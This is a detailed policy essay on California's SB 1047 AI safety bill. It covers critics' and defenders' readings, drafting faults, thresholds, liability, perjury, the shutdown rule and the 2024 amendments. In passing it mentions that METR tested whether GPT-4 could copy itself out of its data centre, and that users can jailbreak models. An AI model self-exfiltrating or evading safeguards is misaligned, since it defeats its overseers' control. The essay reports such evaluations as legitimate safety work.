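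Three imaginary developers illustrate the bill's scope. The first is a start-up that fine-tunes one of Meta's Llama models to answer legal questions. No Llama model then available was near the threshold, so the start-up would have had no duties. Mowshowitz thought Meta's next and largest model might cross the threshold, but Meta later reported using 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which was below it. If the model had crossed it, the start-up's version would have been a derivative, and Meta would have kept the duties to write a protocol and test for hazardous capabilities. Meta would also have had to set "reasonable requirements" for companies that built on its model, and these would probably have applied to the start-up as licence terms. The start-up might also have had to report safety incidents, unless it counted as "an application developer using sourced models", a group that the definition of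 a developer left out. In the Q&A, Mowshowitz concluded that someone in this position has to do "almost nothing", which is more accurate than the "nothing" he shortened it to in *Asterisk*.

SB 1047 had no exemption for research, but a university laboratory training a language model from scratch would have lacked the computing power to reach the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations. The California Senate Judiciary Committee noted that Stanford's natural language processing group had 68 GPUs, the chips that do most AI training. If each performed 10^15 operations a second, roughly the peak speed of a leading chip at the time, the group would have needed about 47 years to reach the threshold. A private university that trained a covered model on donated computers would have had the same duties as Google. A public university might have been exempt, because the bill's definition of a "person" ended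 with "any other nongovernmental organization", which suggests that it excluded state bodies.

In his answer on academics, Mowshowitz also did not mention that the bill could affect them indirectly. Many researchers study models that companies have released, and they would lose access to new ones if the bill made companies more reluctant to publish weights.

Finally, a company planning a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations probably couldn't rule out hazardous capabilities in advance, so it would take on the full set of duties, which had changed little since February. It would have to take precautions before training, test the model afterwards and put safeguards in place before release, and it couldn't train or release the model while an unreasonable risk remained. Its chief technology officer, or someone more senior, would have to certify compliance every year unless the tests allowed the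 company to claim the exemption.

Leading companies already did some of this, as Mowshowitz pointed out, though not under penalty of perjury. OpenAI had tested whether GPT-4 could help people make weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and the non-profit METR had checked whether the model could copy itself out of its data centre.

### Could an honest mistake lead to jail?

Chau wrote that the bill would turn "a paperwork mistake" into a felony. Howard feared it could "inadvertently criminalize" the work of well-intentioned developers. Ball asked whether Steve Jobs and Steve Wozniak would have bothered to found Apple if they had been required to guarantee, at the risk of jail, that nobody would use their computers for serious crimes.

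Perjury is a felony in California, but the state's Penal Code requires a person to wilfully state as true something they know to be false, so an honest mistake is not perjury. Mowshowitz relied on this requirement, and it is enough to refute Chau's claim. He didn't mention section 125 of the code, which treats an unqualified statement of something a person does not know to be true as equivalent to a known falsehood. An executive who signed an unqualified assurance without looking into it would therefore have been taking a risk.

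Developers also promised less in the certificates than Ball implied. A developer claiming an exemption had to give the basis for its conclusion. The yearly certificate had to describe any hazardous capabilities the model might have and assess the risk that the company's own protocol would fail to prevent harm, so an officer could honestly sign it while admitting considerable doubt. Mowshowitz did not make this point, though it would have been a good reply to the Apple comparison.

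He used statistics instead. The Q&A put federal perjury prosecutions at 300 to 400 a year, out of more than 80,000 federal criminal cases. It listed nine convictions in California in 2022 for perjury, contempt and intimidation combined, with none in "the Northern District that includes San Francisco". But the Northern District is a federal court district, so the nine convictions were almost certainly federal too. Lying to California's Department of Technology would be a state crime, and the figures don't show how often state prosecutors bring such cases in county courts. In *Asterisk*, a passage about perjury alone described the nine convictions for all three kinds of offence as "only a handful of prosecutions".

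Chau was worried about "selective weaponization", which even the right figures would not have ruled out. As a commenter on the Q&A argued, a government that wants to punish an innocent person for bad reasons will look for an offence it normally ignores. A low prosecution rate does not protect against that. Mowshowitz came close to conceding this when he wrote that, for a perjury case to go ahead, "The prosecutor needs to be really pissed off." The knowledge requirement offers real protection, because a prosecutor would have to prove knowledge in court, but it would not protect a company from being investigated.

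Mowshowitz also described good faith as "a complete defense" to a civil suit under the bill. The text was much narrower, protecting a developer that had made a good-faith error about the exemption if it reported the error within 30 days of completing training and stopped operating the model until it complied with the other duties. The Q&A mentioned the 30 days but not when they began, so a reader could easily have thought that they ran from the discovery of the error. A developer that found a problem six months after training could not have used this clause. It would have had to argue that its original determination was reasonable, which depended on whether it had considered risks that other developers or official bodies had already identified. The bill had no general good-faith defence for inadequate security or safeguards.

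### Phishing emails and the $500 million threshold

Several critics read "hazardous capability" as covering almost any harm that added up to $500 million. Ball returned to his example of a phishing email to a wastewater plant, which he thought would "quite possibly" count. He also wrote that the bill referred to models causing "tens of millions in damage" through illegal acts of their own, but the bill's figure was at least $500 million.

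Quintin Pope, a machine-learning researcher, offered a more careful version of the argument. The FBI put losses from internet crime in 2023 at about $12.5 billion. If 5 per cent of criminals used whichever open model was best, that model would be involved in about $625 million of damage. Pope argued that every improved open model would then cross the threshold, even if it made no crime worse.

The arithmetic is correct, but most of those losses would not have counted under the bill. Its cyberattack clause covered only attacks on critical infrastructure, and its clause on criminal conduct covered only models that acted autonomously, so neither applied to ordinary fraud committed with a chatbot's help. The harm also had to be significantly more difficult to cause without a covered model, although Mowshowitz wanted to change the baseline for that comparison.

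The bill also had a catch-all clause for other threats of "comparable severity". Mowshowitz argued that this could not mean $500 million of any damage, because the specific clauses would then be pointless. Courts often reason this way, and his reading is probably the better one. A commenter objected that the bill never defined severity, and that a judge could treat the specific clauses as examples and still count a larger amount of some milder harm. Mowshowitz had allowed for something similar, since he thought medical errors or malware emails might qualify if they caused billions of dollars of additional harm. He sensibly recommended clearer wording, but this fits poorly with his statement elsewhere in the Q&A that the bill "very clearly" did not apply to diffuse harms.

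### What reasonable assurance meant

A company without an exemption needed a protocol that provided "reasonable assurance". It could show that following the protocol would keep it from producing a model with a hazardous capability or enabling a derivative with one. Or it could show that its safeguards would be enough to prevent critical harm.

Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher, did not see how any developer could honestly do either. Users can "jailbreak" a model, or trick it into ignoring its safeguards, and nobody knew how to stop them. Others took the phrase to mean that developers had to prove their models safe.

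Mowshowitz answered that "reasonable assurance" is a term from auditing. To explain it, he quoted an answer from Claude Opus, one of Anthropic's language models, and said it matched his own understanding. According to the answer, the term means a high level of confidence short of certainty, which is how auditors use it. But the answer contained no citations to statutes or court decisions, and the bill did not define the term. The auditing sense also might not have fully applied to the bill, because predicting what strangers will do with a new model is harder than checking last year's accounts.

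The rest of the bill was better evidence for his view, because it required developers to review their protocols every year and report the risk that those protocols would prove insufficient. Neither duty would make much sense if the bill had required proof from the start. So the critics who read the standard as requiring proof were wrong, though it was still demanding. When legislators replaced it with "reasonable care" in August, Axios' *The controversial California AI bill that has divided the tech world* (2024) described the new standard as lower.

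Taylor's practical objection was harder to answer. Mowshowitz agreed that jailbreaks were an unsolved problem and said that developers should assume users would get past the safeguards, then test the model on that basis. He believed he could already give reasonable assurance for every public model, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, because none was capable enough to be hazardous. He wrote that at some point developers would no longer be able to give that assurance, and that they should then change what they did.

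Open models would reach that point first. A company that has published its model's weights can't watch for misuse or cut off a user, so it would have had to show that the model was safe even with its safeguards removed. The Q&A said one possible downside of the bill was that this requirement might eventually put a "de facto cap" on the capabilities of open models, at some unknown level above GPT-4, while closed models could go further.

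This was a large concession to Howard and Ball, and it was missing from the shorter version in *Asterisk*. In his answer about open source there, Mowshowitz said that the bill banned no existing open model and that only a handful of developers, such as Meta, might have obligations later. Both statements were fair, but the critics were mostly worried about future models. *Asterisk* readers did not learn that Mowshowitz, the bill's best-known defender, partly shared the critics' expectation.

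John Pressman, another critic, proposed a cost-benefit test in place of a fixed limit on harm. He argued that any popular general-purpose technology will help some criminals, so a fixed limit mostly restricts how much influence the technology can have. He pointed to the Federal Trade Commission, which he understood to weigh a product's benefits against its harms. Mowshowitz accepted the general argument, though he thought people were overestimating how many harms the bill counted. His main objection was that the commission acts after a product is on sale, and no one can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. He was open to requiring developers to pass a cost-benefit test, including full safety testing, before release.

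### Approval and the Frontier Model Division

Critics often said that a regulator could hold a model back. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* quotes Jon Askonas, of the Foundation for American Innovation, who said developers would have to "cast themselves on the mercy of regulators". Mowshowitz replied that no developer had to wait for the government's approval. The bill's text supports him, since a developer that claimed the exemption after training could file its certificate up to 30 days after release.

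Chau's group went much further. It said the Frontier Model Division would have "police powers" and could "throw model developers in jail for the thoughtcrime of doing AI research". Chau also wrote of "military power". The bill contained none of these powers. The closest provision required the division to advise on which AI incidents might amount to a state of emergency and what the governor could order in response, and it specified that this guidance would not change the governor's authority.

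Mowshowitz then understated what the Division could do. Asked whether the bill created a new regulatory agency, he answered "No", saying the Division would sit inside the existing Department of Technology. In *Asterisk* he listed five of its functions, such as issuing guidance and publishing incident reports, and added, "That's all." Under the April text, the Division had fourteen numbered tasks, including advising the Attorney General on possible violations, charging fees and setting up an accreditation scheme for outside reviewers.

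The Division's guidance also had legal force. The bill required the Division to issue standards, including more specific requirements under developers' statutory duties. Developers without an exemption had to "implement all covered guidance", including the Division's, and their protocols had to meet any further criteria it set. Mowshowitz was therefore wrong to say in *Asterisk* that "the government does not dictate" what the safety plans look like.

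A month earlier, the Judiciary Committee had said the bill "establishes a state entity to oversee the development of these models", which is hard to reconcile with a flat "No". Axios later called the Division "a new regulatory body just for AI". But it was a weak regulator, with no power to license, inspect or fine anyone. The Future of Life Institute, which supported the bill, complained about this weakness, telling the committee that large companies "should not be grading their own homework" and asking for either audits by the Division or mandatory outside audits.

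As Mowshowitz said, the Attorney General would have enforced the bill. In his answer on liability, he listed only a civil penalty proportional to the model's training cost and added, "That is it," though he mentioned compensation for actual harm elsewhere in the Q&A. A court could also have awarded damages, including punitive damages, to people who suffered harm, and ordered the company to shut down or delete the model.

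In June, the California Assembly's privacy committee proposed placing the Division under a new Board of Frontier Models and letting the Division update the definition of a covered model from 2027. That would have given the Division a say in which companies the law covered, which most people would call a regulatory power. Legislators removed the Division from the bill in the August amendments, before it had been created.

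## The drafting faults supporters admitted, and what became of them

In his Q&A of 2 May, Mowshowitz told most critics of SB 1047 that they had misread it, but he conceded that some had found real mistakes. He asked legislators for two important changes: a limit on how much further training a derivative model could receive, and a different comparison for deciding whether a model had a hazardous capability. He also listed several smaller corrections.

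Two other sympathetic writers then published their own assessments. Scott Alexander, in *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill*, started out suspicious of anything the California legislature might pass but concluded that this was "actually a pretty good bill". He sorted the objections into "dumb" and reasonable ones, and agreed with several of the reasonable ones. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, spent about four hours on his guide and later regretted the loss of the limited duty exemption. He thought the bill was good on the whole, provided that legislators fixed the definition of a derivative model. Alexander relied on Mowshowitz's two articles, and Greenblatt cited Mowshowitz on both of the main faults, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if all three had found the faults independently.

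The Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 on 21 May with both main faults still in it. The first repairs came on 5 June.

### Derivative models with no limit on further training

The April text counted any modified copy of a model as a derivative and excluded only "an entirely independently trained" model. The main duties applied to covered models that were not derivatives. Pope, Askonas and Chau pointed out that a company could therefore start from someone else's weights, train them for as long as it liked, and avoid those duties.

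In Mowshowitz's example, a company called Acme uses another 10^27 operations to train Llama-3 400B, the large model Meta was then developing, into Acme-5, a model at the level people expected of GPT-5. Going by Meta's later figure of 3.8 × 10^25 operations for Llama-3 400B, Acme would have done about 26 times as much computation as Meta, or 96 per cent of the total. The April text would still have treated Acme-5 as a derivative of Meta's model.

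Mowshowitz objected that this made Meta, rather than Acme, responsible for Acme's work. But by Meta's real figure, Llama-3 400B was below the threshold of 10^26 operations, so Meta had no duties either unless the model met the bill's separate performance test. Acme-5 would have been a covered model, but it was exempt as a derivative, and nobody would have had to write a safety protocol for it.

If Meta's model had been covered, Meta would have had the opposite problem. It would have had to consider what its model could do after other people modified it, and the bill counted any amount of additional training as a modification. As Pope argued, enough extra training could make any open model dangerous, however harmless it was on release. Another critic, who posts as xlr8harder, wrongly thought a developer might not even be able to release untrained weights. An untrained model can't be a covered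 model, because no operations have gone into training it. A more likely abuse was for someone to train those weights into a powerful model and call the result a derivative.

Alexander thought it would be "weird" for a third party to spend tens of millions of dollars improving another company's model, and that a judge would probably refuse to blame the original developer, but he agreed that the law should be clearer. He didn't mention that the third party would escape its own duties, which was a stronger reason to use the loophole.

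Mowshowitz proposed that a new developer should take over responsibility once its further training exceeded 25 per cent of the original computation or 10^26 operations, whichever was lower, though he was open to other percentages. Greenblatt also suggested 25 per cent, but wanted a matching limit on spending, because a company can improve a model by paying for better data instead of more computation. He admitted the spending limit might be hard to enforce.

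Nick Moran, another critic, objected to holding the first developer responsible at all. He compared an open model to a blank book, whose seller isn't to blame for what someone writes in it. For example, a developer might leave all chemistry out of the training data, and someone else might then fine-tune the model on chemical weapons manuals. Mowshowitz answered that if a cheap fine-tune can produce a weapons adviser, the developer has done most of the work of building it, and the result may be much more useful to a terrorist than the manuals alone. He accepted the blank book comparison only where the fine-tuning cost about as much as the original training. This is a reasonable way to divide responsibility, though many cases fall between a cheap fine-tune and one that costs as much as the original training.

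The 5 June version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) adopted the 25 per cent limit without the alternative of 10^26 operations. It also required developers to give fine-tuners enough information to work out whether they had crossed the limit. The next day, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* (2024), Mowshowitz called this "The Big Fix" and "essentially how I suggested this clause be fixed".

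The 25 per cent rule lasted about two weeks. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the analysis for the hearing on 18 June, replaced it with a fixed limit of 3 × 10^25 operations. The three rules give quite different results for large models:

| Computation used for the original model | Limit proposed by Mowshowitz | Limit in the 5 June text | Limit in the committee's text |
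|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations | 2.5 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 |
| 4 × 10^26 operations | 10^26 | 10^26 | 3 × 10^25 |
| 10^27 operations | 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^25 |

The fixed limit changed little for the smallest covered models. For a model trained with 10^27 operations, it moved responsibility to the fine-tuner once fine-tuning used 3 per cent of the original computation instead of 25 per cent, which helped developers of very large open models. The committee didn't explain why it preferred a fixed number. One practical advantage is that a fine-tuner can apply it without knowing how the original developer trained the model, and the committee deleted the duty to share that information.

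The committee explained why it still wasn't satisfied. According to leaked figures, OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens, or small pieces of text. OpenAI's guidance suggested that fine-tuning on roughly 200,000 tokens, about 65 million times fewer, is enough to start changing a model's behaviour. The committee doubted that a developer could guarantee a model's safety against all fine-tuning below the limit. The comparison shows that light fine-tuning can change how a model behaves, but not that it can add a dangerous ability. The committee kept the limit and proposed letting the Frontier Model Division revise it from 2027.

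In July, the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) still described a limit based on computation alone. The August amendments added a minimum cost of $10 million, which Mowshowitz recorded in his *Guide to SB 1047*. He took from Jack Clark of Anthropic a rough estimate that 10^26 operations cost about $70 million in 2024, which puts 3 × 10^25 at about $21 million. The minimum would therefore have made little difference until prices fell by more than half. It also meant that the state could not make small fine-tuners responsible just by lowering the computation limit, because only the legislature could change the dollar figure. But the drafters put the same $10 million into the definition of a derivative, which created the gap for cheap fine-tuning described earlier.

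The final version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have given Acme all the duties for Acme-5. Because Meta's model wasn't covered, Acme's 10^27 operations, which Clark estimated would cost about $700 million, would have counted as training a new covered model. If Meta's model had been covered, Acme would have used 33 times the fine-tuning limit.

The committee also closed a loophole that neither Mowshowitz nor Greenblatt had listed. The bill counted an unmodified copy of a model as a derivative and didn't require the copy to belong to someone else, so a developer could have trained a model, copied it to different hardware and claimed the copy was exempt. The committee's text made developers responsible for both their models and the derivatives.

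Mowshowitz had published the figure in the 25 per cent rule five weeks earlier, but he wasn't the rule's only possible source. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, had already made a similar suggestion when the Q&A appeared, and the center's sister organisation co-sponsored the bill. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* attributed the June amendments to feedback from industry groups, though it quoted Mowshowitz to explain the rule. *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote* (Zeff, 2024) reported that Wiener said in August he had made his earlier changes "to accommodate the unique needs of the open source community", but he didn't say who had suggested the wording.

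### The baseline for hazardous capability

The April text counted a capability as hazardous only if the harm it enabled would have been much harder to cause without "access to a covered model". The baseline was a world with no covered models, rather than one missing only the model in question.

Mowshowitz thought there was a good reason for this. Suppose two companies sell models that are equally good at helping people attack power stations. If the law compared each model with a world that still contained the other, each company could say attackers would have used the other's model, and neither model would count as hazardous.

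But the comparison also counted ordinary usefulness. A criminal gang that uses a covered model to run its payroll is better off than it would be without such models, even if the model contains no information about weapons. Pope's calculation, in which 5 per cent of $12.5 billion in cybercrime came to $625 million, depended partly on this. Most of that crime fell outside the bill because it didn't involve critical infrastructure. But suppose the whole $625 million came from attacks on power and water companies, and the attackers had switched from last year's best covered model to a new one. The new model could count as hazardous even though it added nothing to the damage, because the damage exceeded the $500 million threshold and the attacks might have been significantly more difficult without any covered models.

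Mowshowitz proposed comparing each model with covered models "known to be safe". Under that test, a new model isn't hazardous if the attackers could have done as well with a safe one. The two companies with equally dangerous models would have no excuse, because neither could point to a safe alternative. Greenblatt thought the change was reasonable but not very important, since the models just above the threshold weren't going to be very capable.

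The proposal has a weakness when progress is gradual. If each new model makes attacks only slightly easier than the last safe one did, none makes them significantly easier, so a dangerous model could still pass the test after enough small steps.

Charles Foster, an AI researcher, described a case in which developer A releases a safe model, developer B releases an unsafe one, and developer C cheaply combines the two. The bill counted a model combined with other software as a derivative, so A might have had to answer for the combination. Foster argued that A was "clearly not at fault", and that a limit on further training wouldn't help because C had done hardly any. Mowshowitz replied that his new baseline would cover most of this, since C could have used some other safe model in place of A's. He was also willing to add a separate clause.

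The 5 June text changed the baseline to a world without covered models that do "not qualify for a limited duty exemption", so the comparison now allowed for safe covered models, as Mowshowitz had asked. The wording was hard to follow. MultiState took it to mean that exempt models couldn't have hazardous capabilities. Mowshowitz read it much the same way at first, and credited Foster with noticing that it also changed the baseline.

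Two weeks later the committee also undid this repair, removing both the exemption and the comparison that depended on it. It argued that the comparison could excuse too much. For example, if an autonomous robot went on a stabbing spree, its developer might escape the law because anyone could have done the same with a knife. According to the committee, Wiener and the sponsors had only meant to exclude information that people could easily find elsewhere. The committee therefore excluded harms caused by publicly accessible information, but acknowledged that this wording was flawed because the information online might have come from another advanced model.

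The committee's version gave Pope's case less protection than the 5 June text had, because its exclusion for public information would cover a chatbot that repeats Wikipedia but not one that writes emails or organises a gang's schedule. The final text required a covered model to have "materially enabled" the harm, and its clause on cyberattacks required the model to conduct the attack or provide "precise instructions" for it, so general office work wouldn't have counted. The final text also limited the exclusion to information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from sources other than covered models, which fixed the flaw the committee had acknowledged.

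The final bill addressed Foster's case in a separate clause. It excluded harms from a covered model combined with other software, "including other models", if the covered model hadn't materially contributed to the other software's ability to cause those harms. The committee's June text had no such clause, so legislators added it later in the summer.

### Smaller faults

Mowshowitz wanted the $500 million damage threshold to rise with inflation, so that the law wouldn't become stricter as prices rose. The 5 June text provided for yearly adjustments from 2026, and they stayed in the bill.

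The "2024" performance test was more contentious. Its wording left unclear which point in 2024 it meant, and whether the standard was the best or the worst model trained with 10^26 operations. Mowshowitz thought the intention was obvious, because if a company wasted 10^26 operations on a model no better than GPT-3.5, that shouldn't bring every model of that quality under the law. He still asked for clearer wording. Greenblatt wanted to delete the test and rely on the number of operations alone, mainly because that was simpler and developers can manipulate benchmark scores.

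Legislators deleted the test on 5 June and required covered models to cost more than $100 million, which neither writer had proposed. Mowshowitz called this "The Big Flip" and blamed it on lobbyists and "hyperbolic false claims". He predicted that the minimum would weaken the bill every year as computing became cheaper. If 10^26 operations cost $70 million, a developer could already use about 1.4 × 10^26 before reaching it. Alexander had similarly warned that a threshold that rose automatically would one day exempt dangerous models, although he accepted that 10^26 operations might be cheap enough for academics in thirty years. The amendment removed a real ambiguity, but the $100 million minimum looks more like a concession than a drafting correction. MultiState reported that Wiener had made it in response to critics who worried about smaller developers.

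Howard had objected that the Frontier Model Division's fees would burden small companies. Mowshowitz suggested exempting those companies, which he said would be "at worst a small mistake". Legislators never added the exemption. The June texts kept the fees, but they no longer appear in the official summary of the final bill, probably because the Division had been removed.

Mowshowitz's list of problems omitted the ban on starting to train a model that posed an unreasonable risk, but Alexander quoted the ban in full and wrote that it "makes less sense than all the other rules". He pointed out that a developer can test a finished model, but this rule seemed to require the developer to know the answer before the model existed. He wondered whether it just gave the state a way to get angry at a company whenever something went wrong. The rule had some merit, since someone could steal a model during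 training, or the model could cause harm by itself, but the bill already required security measures for that period. The ban was still in the 5 June text. The committee later deleted it without giving a reason, although it explained most of its other changes.

Greenblatt's more basic objection was that the bill's definition of hazardous capability set too low a bar. He wanted the law to concentrate on much larger disasters, and one test he suggested was whether a model could help a team of fewer than twenty people kill more than a million. He thought a lower bar might do more harm than good because it would in practice stop developers from publishing models whose risks were still modest. Legislators kept the $500 million threshold.

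| Fault | Supporters who conceded it | 5 June text | Committee's June text | Final text, after the August amendments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit on further training of derivatives | Mowshowitz, Alexander, Greenblatt | Limit of 25% of original computation | Fixed limit of 3 × 10^25 operations | Same limit, plus a $10m minimum |
| Comparison with a world without covered models | Mowshowitz, Greenblatt | Comparison allows for exempt models | No comparison; excludes harm from public information | Narrower exclusion; model must "materially" enable harm |
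| Blame for a safe model combined with an unsafe one | Mowshowitz, in part | Partly covered by the new comparison | No specific protection | Separate exclusion |
| No adjustment for inflation | Mowshowitz | Yearly adjustment from 2026 | Same | Same |
| Unclear "2024" performance test | Mowshowitz, Greenblatt | No test; $100m minimum instead | Same | Same |
| Fees for small companies | Mowshowitz | No change | No change | No fees in the official summary |
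| Ban on starting risky training | Alexander | No change | No ban | No ban |

### Changes made for the bill's opponents

Legislators also changed parts of the bill that its supporters had defended. The clearest evidence of why is for the August amendments. Zeff quotes Wiener as saying that these addressed "the core concerns expressed by Anthropic and many others in the industry". Wiener was describing the amendments as a group, and the evidence of the reasons for individual changes varies.

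There is fairly good evidence that critics brought about the removal of the Frontier Model Division. Mowshowitz reported that Anthropic had asked legislators to remove it, and that Cowen and Ball had warned that a new regulator would look for things to regulate. Anthropic's request probably had more influence, since Wiener named the company. The Division's guidance was already non-binding before the removal, because the committee's June text only required developers to "consider" it. A Board of Frontier Models remained, with nine members instead of the five planned in June.

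It is less clear who persuaded legislators to drop the penalty of perjury. Chau, Howard and Ball had attacked it, while Mowshowitz and Alexander thought it harmless. Alexander, a doctor, wrote that he certified "half of the stuff" he did in an average day under penalty of perjury, including medical leave forms. Supporters gave up little by losing the penalty if prosecutions were as rare as they believed. The final bill still required a senior officer to sign a yearly statement of compliance.

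Legislators changed the "reasonable assurance" standard twice, for different reasons. On 5 June they added that the term "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty", which corrected critics who had read it as a demand for proof. They also made it the standard for the limited duty exemption. Mowshowitz had already described the exemption that way in *Asterisk*, which was wrong when he wrote it but became correct with the amendment. Alexander's explanation, that the term meant "you jumped through the right number of hoops", was still too relaxed, because a developer's protocol had to give assurance about the risk itself as well as the procedure. In August legislators replaced the term with "reasonable care", which Mowshowitz called "a more relaxed standard". He had never considered the old standard a mistake, so this change was a concession.

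The removal of the limited duty exemption in June is harder to classify. The Assembly committee gave as one reason the California Chamber of Commerce's "catch-22" complaint, which the Senate Judiciary Committee had rightly rejected in April. The Assembly committee's better reason was that it made little sense to exempt some very large models completely if the bill assumed that such models were inherently risky.

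Removing the exemption that critics had attacked all spring made the bill more demanding. Every developer of a covered model now had to write a protocol and assess the risks, even if its model was weaker than one other companies had already shown to be safe. Greenblatt had expected most models just above the threshold to qualify for the exemption. After its removal, he became less sure the bill was a good idea, though he still thought it would probably do more good than harm.

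## Summer 2024: open letters and fact-checks on the shutdown rule and liability

In June 2024, two of Silicon Valley's best-known investors, a16z and Y Combinator, began campaigning against SB 1047, and much of the argument moved from newsletters to open letters. According to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*, a16z set up a website, stopsb1047.com, with a form letter that Californians could send to their representatives. Y Combinator organised its own letter, which more than 130 start-up founders signed, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024).

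Wiener answered both firms on 1 July. Jaikumar Ramaswamy, a16z's chief legal officer, replied on 2 August. Within days, Fei-Fei Li published an essay against the bill in *Fortune* and Representative Zoe Lofgren wrote to Wiener. Garrison Lovely then accused a16z of lying, first in *The Nation* and later in a fact-check written with *Transformer*. The Brookings Institution, a think tank, reviewed the dispute on 27 September, two days before the veto. Legislators amended the bill five times between 5 June and 22 August, so several of these writers were describing a text that had just changed or soon would.

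### What the investors told founders in June

On 19 June, Anjney Midha, a partner at a16z, set out the firm's case in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (Midha, 2024). Midha wanted "zero liability at the model layer", meaning the law would punish people who misuse AI, not the companies that build it. That policy position does not depend on how one reads the bill, but Midha also made several claims about the bill's text, and they were mostly wrong.

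Supporters most strongly attacked the claim that developers would have to "prove that their models can't possibly be used" for any of the listed harms. The bill's text that day required only "reasonable assurance", and legislators had added a sentence two weeks earlier specifying that this did not mean certainty.

Midha also warned that the threshold of 10^26 operations would soon cover small companies, because more efficient models would match the abilities of larger ones. The objection was good in the spring, when the bill compared models by performance. After legislators deleted that comparison on 5 June, a model that needed fewer operations to reach the same ability was less likely to be covered.

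Midha's last complaint was that nobody knew what counted towards the new $100 million minimum, including whether researchers' salaries or the cost of acquiring data did. The California Legislature's 5 June text settled most of this by counting only the cost of the computing power used to train the model, at average cloud prices. Midha's question about fine-tuning was better, since the text left unclear whether a company that fine-tuned someone else's model had to include the cost of the original.

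Y Combinator's letter claimed that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse", but the knowledge requirement for perjury rules this out. The letter also suggested that a "frontier model" designation might apply to Google's search algorithm. Wiener (2024) replied in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*. He correctly pointed to the thresholds for computation and cost, which exclude ordinary software however broadly a court reads "artificial intelligence". He also said that the bill did not use the term "frontier model", but it appeared, without a legal definition, in the name of the Frontier Model Division.

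Midha described founders as "blindsided". Wiener wrote that he had published an outline in September 2023 and that Y Combinator was among the first groups he contacted, although a16z became involved later. He was still waiting for detailed amendments from either firm. Ramaswamy's reply proposed no wording. Its most specific request was that Wiener "seriously reconsider" the sworn certificates.

### How the shutdown rule changed

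SB 1047 required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of a covered model. Critics called this a kill switch and argued that it would end open release. If the duty extended to copies that other people had downloaded, a company could not lawfully publish the weights of any covered model. The definition of a full shutdown went through four versions in about three months.

| Text | The covered model itself | Copies and derivatives | Exclusion for open licences |
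|---|---|---|---|
| 16 May | On devices "within the custody, control, or possession of a person" | Same limit | No |
| 5 June | On devices held by the original developer or the operator of a computing cluster | Same limit | Yes |
| 20 June and 3 July | "A covered model", with no mention of control | Derivatives "controlled by a developer" | No |
| Final text, August | "A covered model controlled by a developer" | Derivatives "controlled by a developer" | No |

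In the May text, "a person" most naturally meant the developer who had to build the shutdown ability, but literally it could have meant anyone with a copy of the model. The 5 June text specified who was meant. It also excluded models that users had obtained under a licence "not granted by the licensor on a discretionary basis" and not separately negotiated. MultiState explained this as a response to open-source developers, who usually offer everyone the same licence. The exclusion was awkwardly worded, and the California Chamber of Commerce complained that it was too hard to interpret.

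The California Assembly's privacy committee then tried to simplify the rule. It wanted to let developers build the shutdown ability into the hardware that runs a model rather than the model itself, and it assured the open-source community that it could "rest easy". But its rewrite removed the reference to custody and the exclusion for open licences. It put the words "controlled by a developer" in the clause on derivatives but not in the clause on covered models.

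The committee's text also defined a full shutdown as stopping "any" of three things: the training, the model or the derivatives. Under a literal reading, a developer that could halt only the training would have complied. The final text changed "any" to "all".

Wiener told the investors on 1 July that recent amendments had made it "crystal clear" that the duty ended when a model left the developer's possession. That was what he and the committee intended, but the new wording was less clear than the version it replaced. In Andreessen Horowitz's *Senate Bill 1047* (2024), Ramaswamy wrote that the duty applied to all covered models "whether in the control of the developer or not". He argued that it depended on the developer's control only for derivatives. Courts often assume that a drafter who limits one clause but not the one beside it did so deliberately.

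Wiener's reading was still better, because the bill classed "an unmodified copy of a covered model" as a derivative. A downloaded copy was therefore a derivative, and the shutdown rule covered it only if the developer controlled it. "A covered model" would then have meant the original on the developer's own machines. The committee's analysis supports this reading, and Ramaswamy noted in the letter that courts consult legislative history when a law is ambiguous. Elsewhere, Ramaswamy quoted the second item in the bill's list of derivatives, which came right after unmodified copies.

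Ramaswamy's two other objections to the rule were weaker. He argued that every model would need a kill switch because developers can't know before training whether a model will be covered. But by then the test for coverage depended on planned computation and its price, which a developer can estimate in advance. He also compared a kill switch to a back door that hackers could exploit. That would be a serious problem if the switch were hidden in a model's weights, but under the committee's definition a developer could stop the machines instead.

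### Fei-Fei Li's essay and two verdicts on it

Li wrote in *Fortune* that "This kill switch will devastate the open-source community." Her standing in the field gave the claim much more weight than it had from an investor. Lovely (2024) pointed out in *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* that a16z had recently invested in Li's AI company and that *Fortune* had not disclosed this. The omission was a good reason to check what she had written.

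The two main fact-checks disagreed. Lovely's *Lies and deception*, written with *Transformer*, called Li's statement false. It cited Wiener's letter, including the phrase "crystal clear", but did not quote the definition. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) compared the two clauses and found the question "more ambiguous". It noted that the bill limited the duty for derivatives, including unmodified copies, but did not qualify "a covered model". Li published her essay while the bill still had that wording, and legislators later added "controlled by a developer" to the clause.

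Brookings was fairer on this point than Li, who had stated a disputed reading as fact, or *Transformer*, which did much the same with the opposite reading. But Brookings went too far in writing that earlier versions had "unambiguously" required the developer to control the model, because the May text referred only to "a person".

Even on a16z's preferred reading, "devastate" was a prediction about models that did not yet exist. No open model had been trained with 10^26 operations, so the rule would not have affected anything developers could download in August 2024. The damage would have come later, if companies such as Meta had stopped publishing their largest models.

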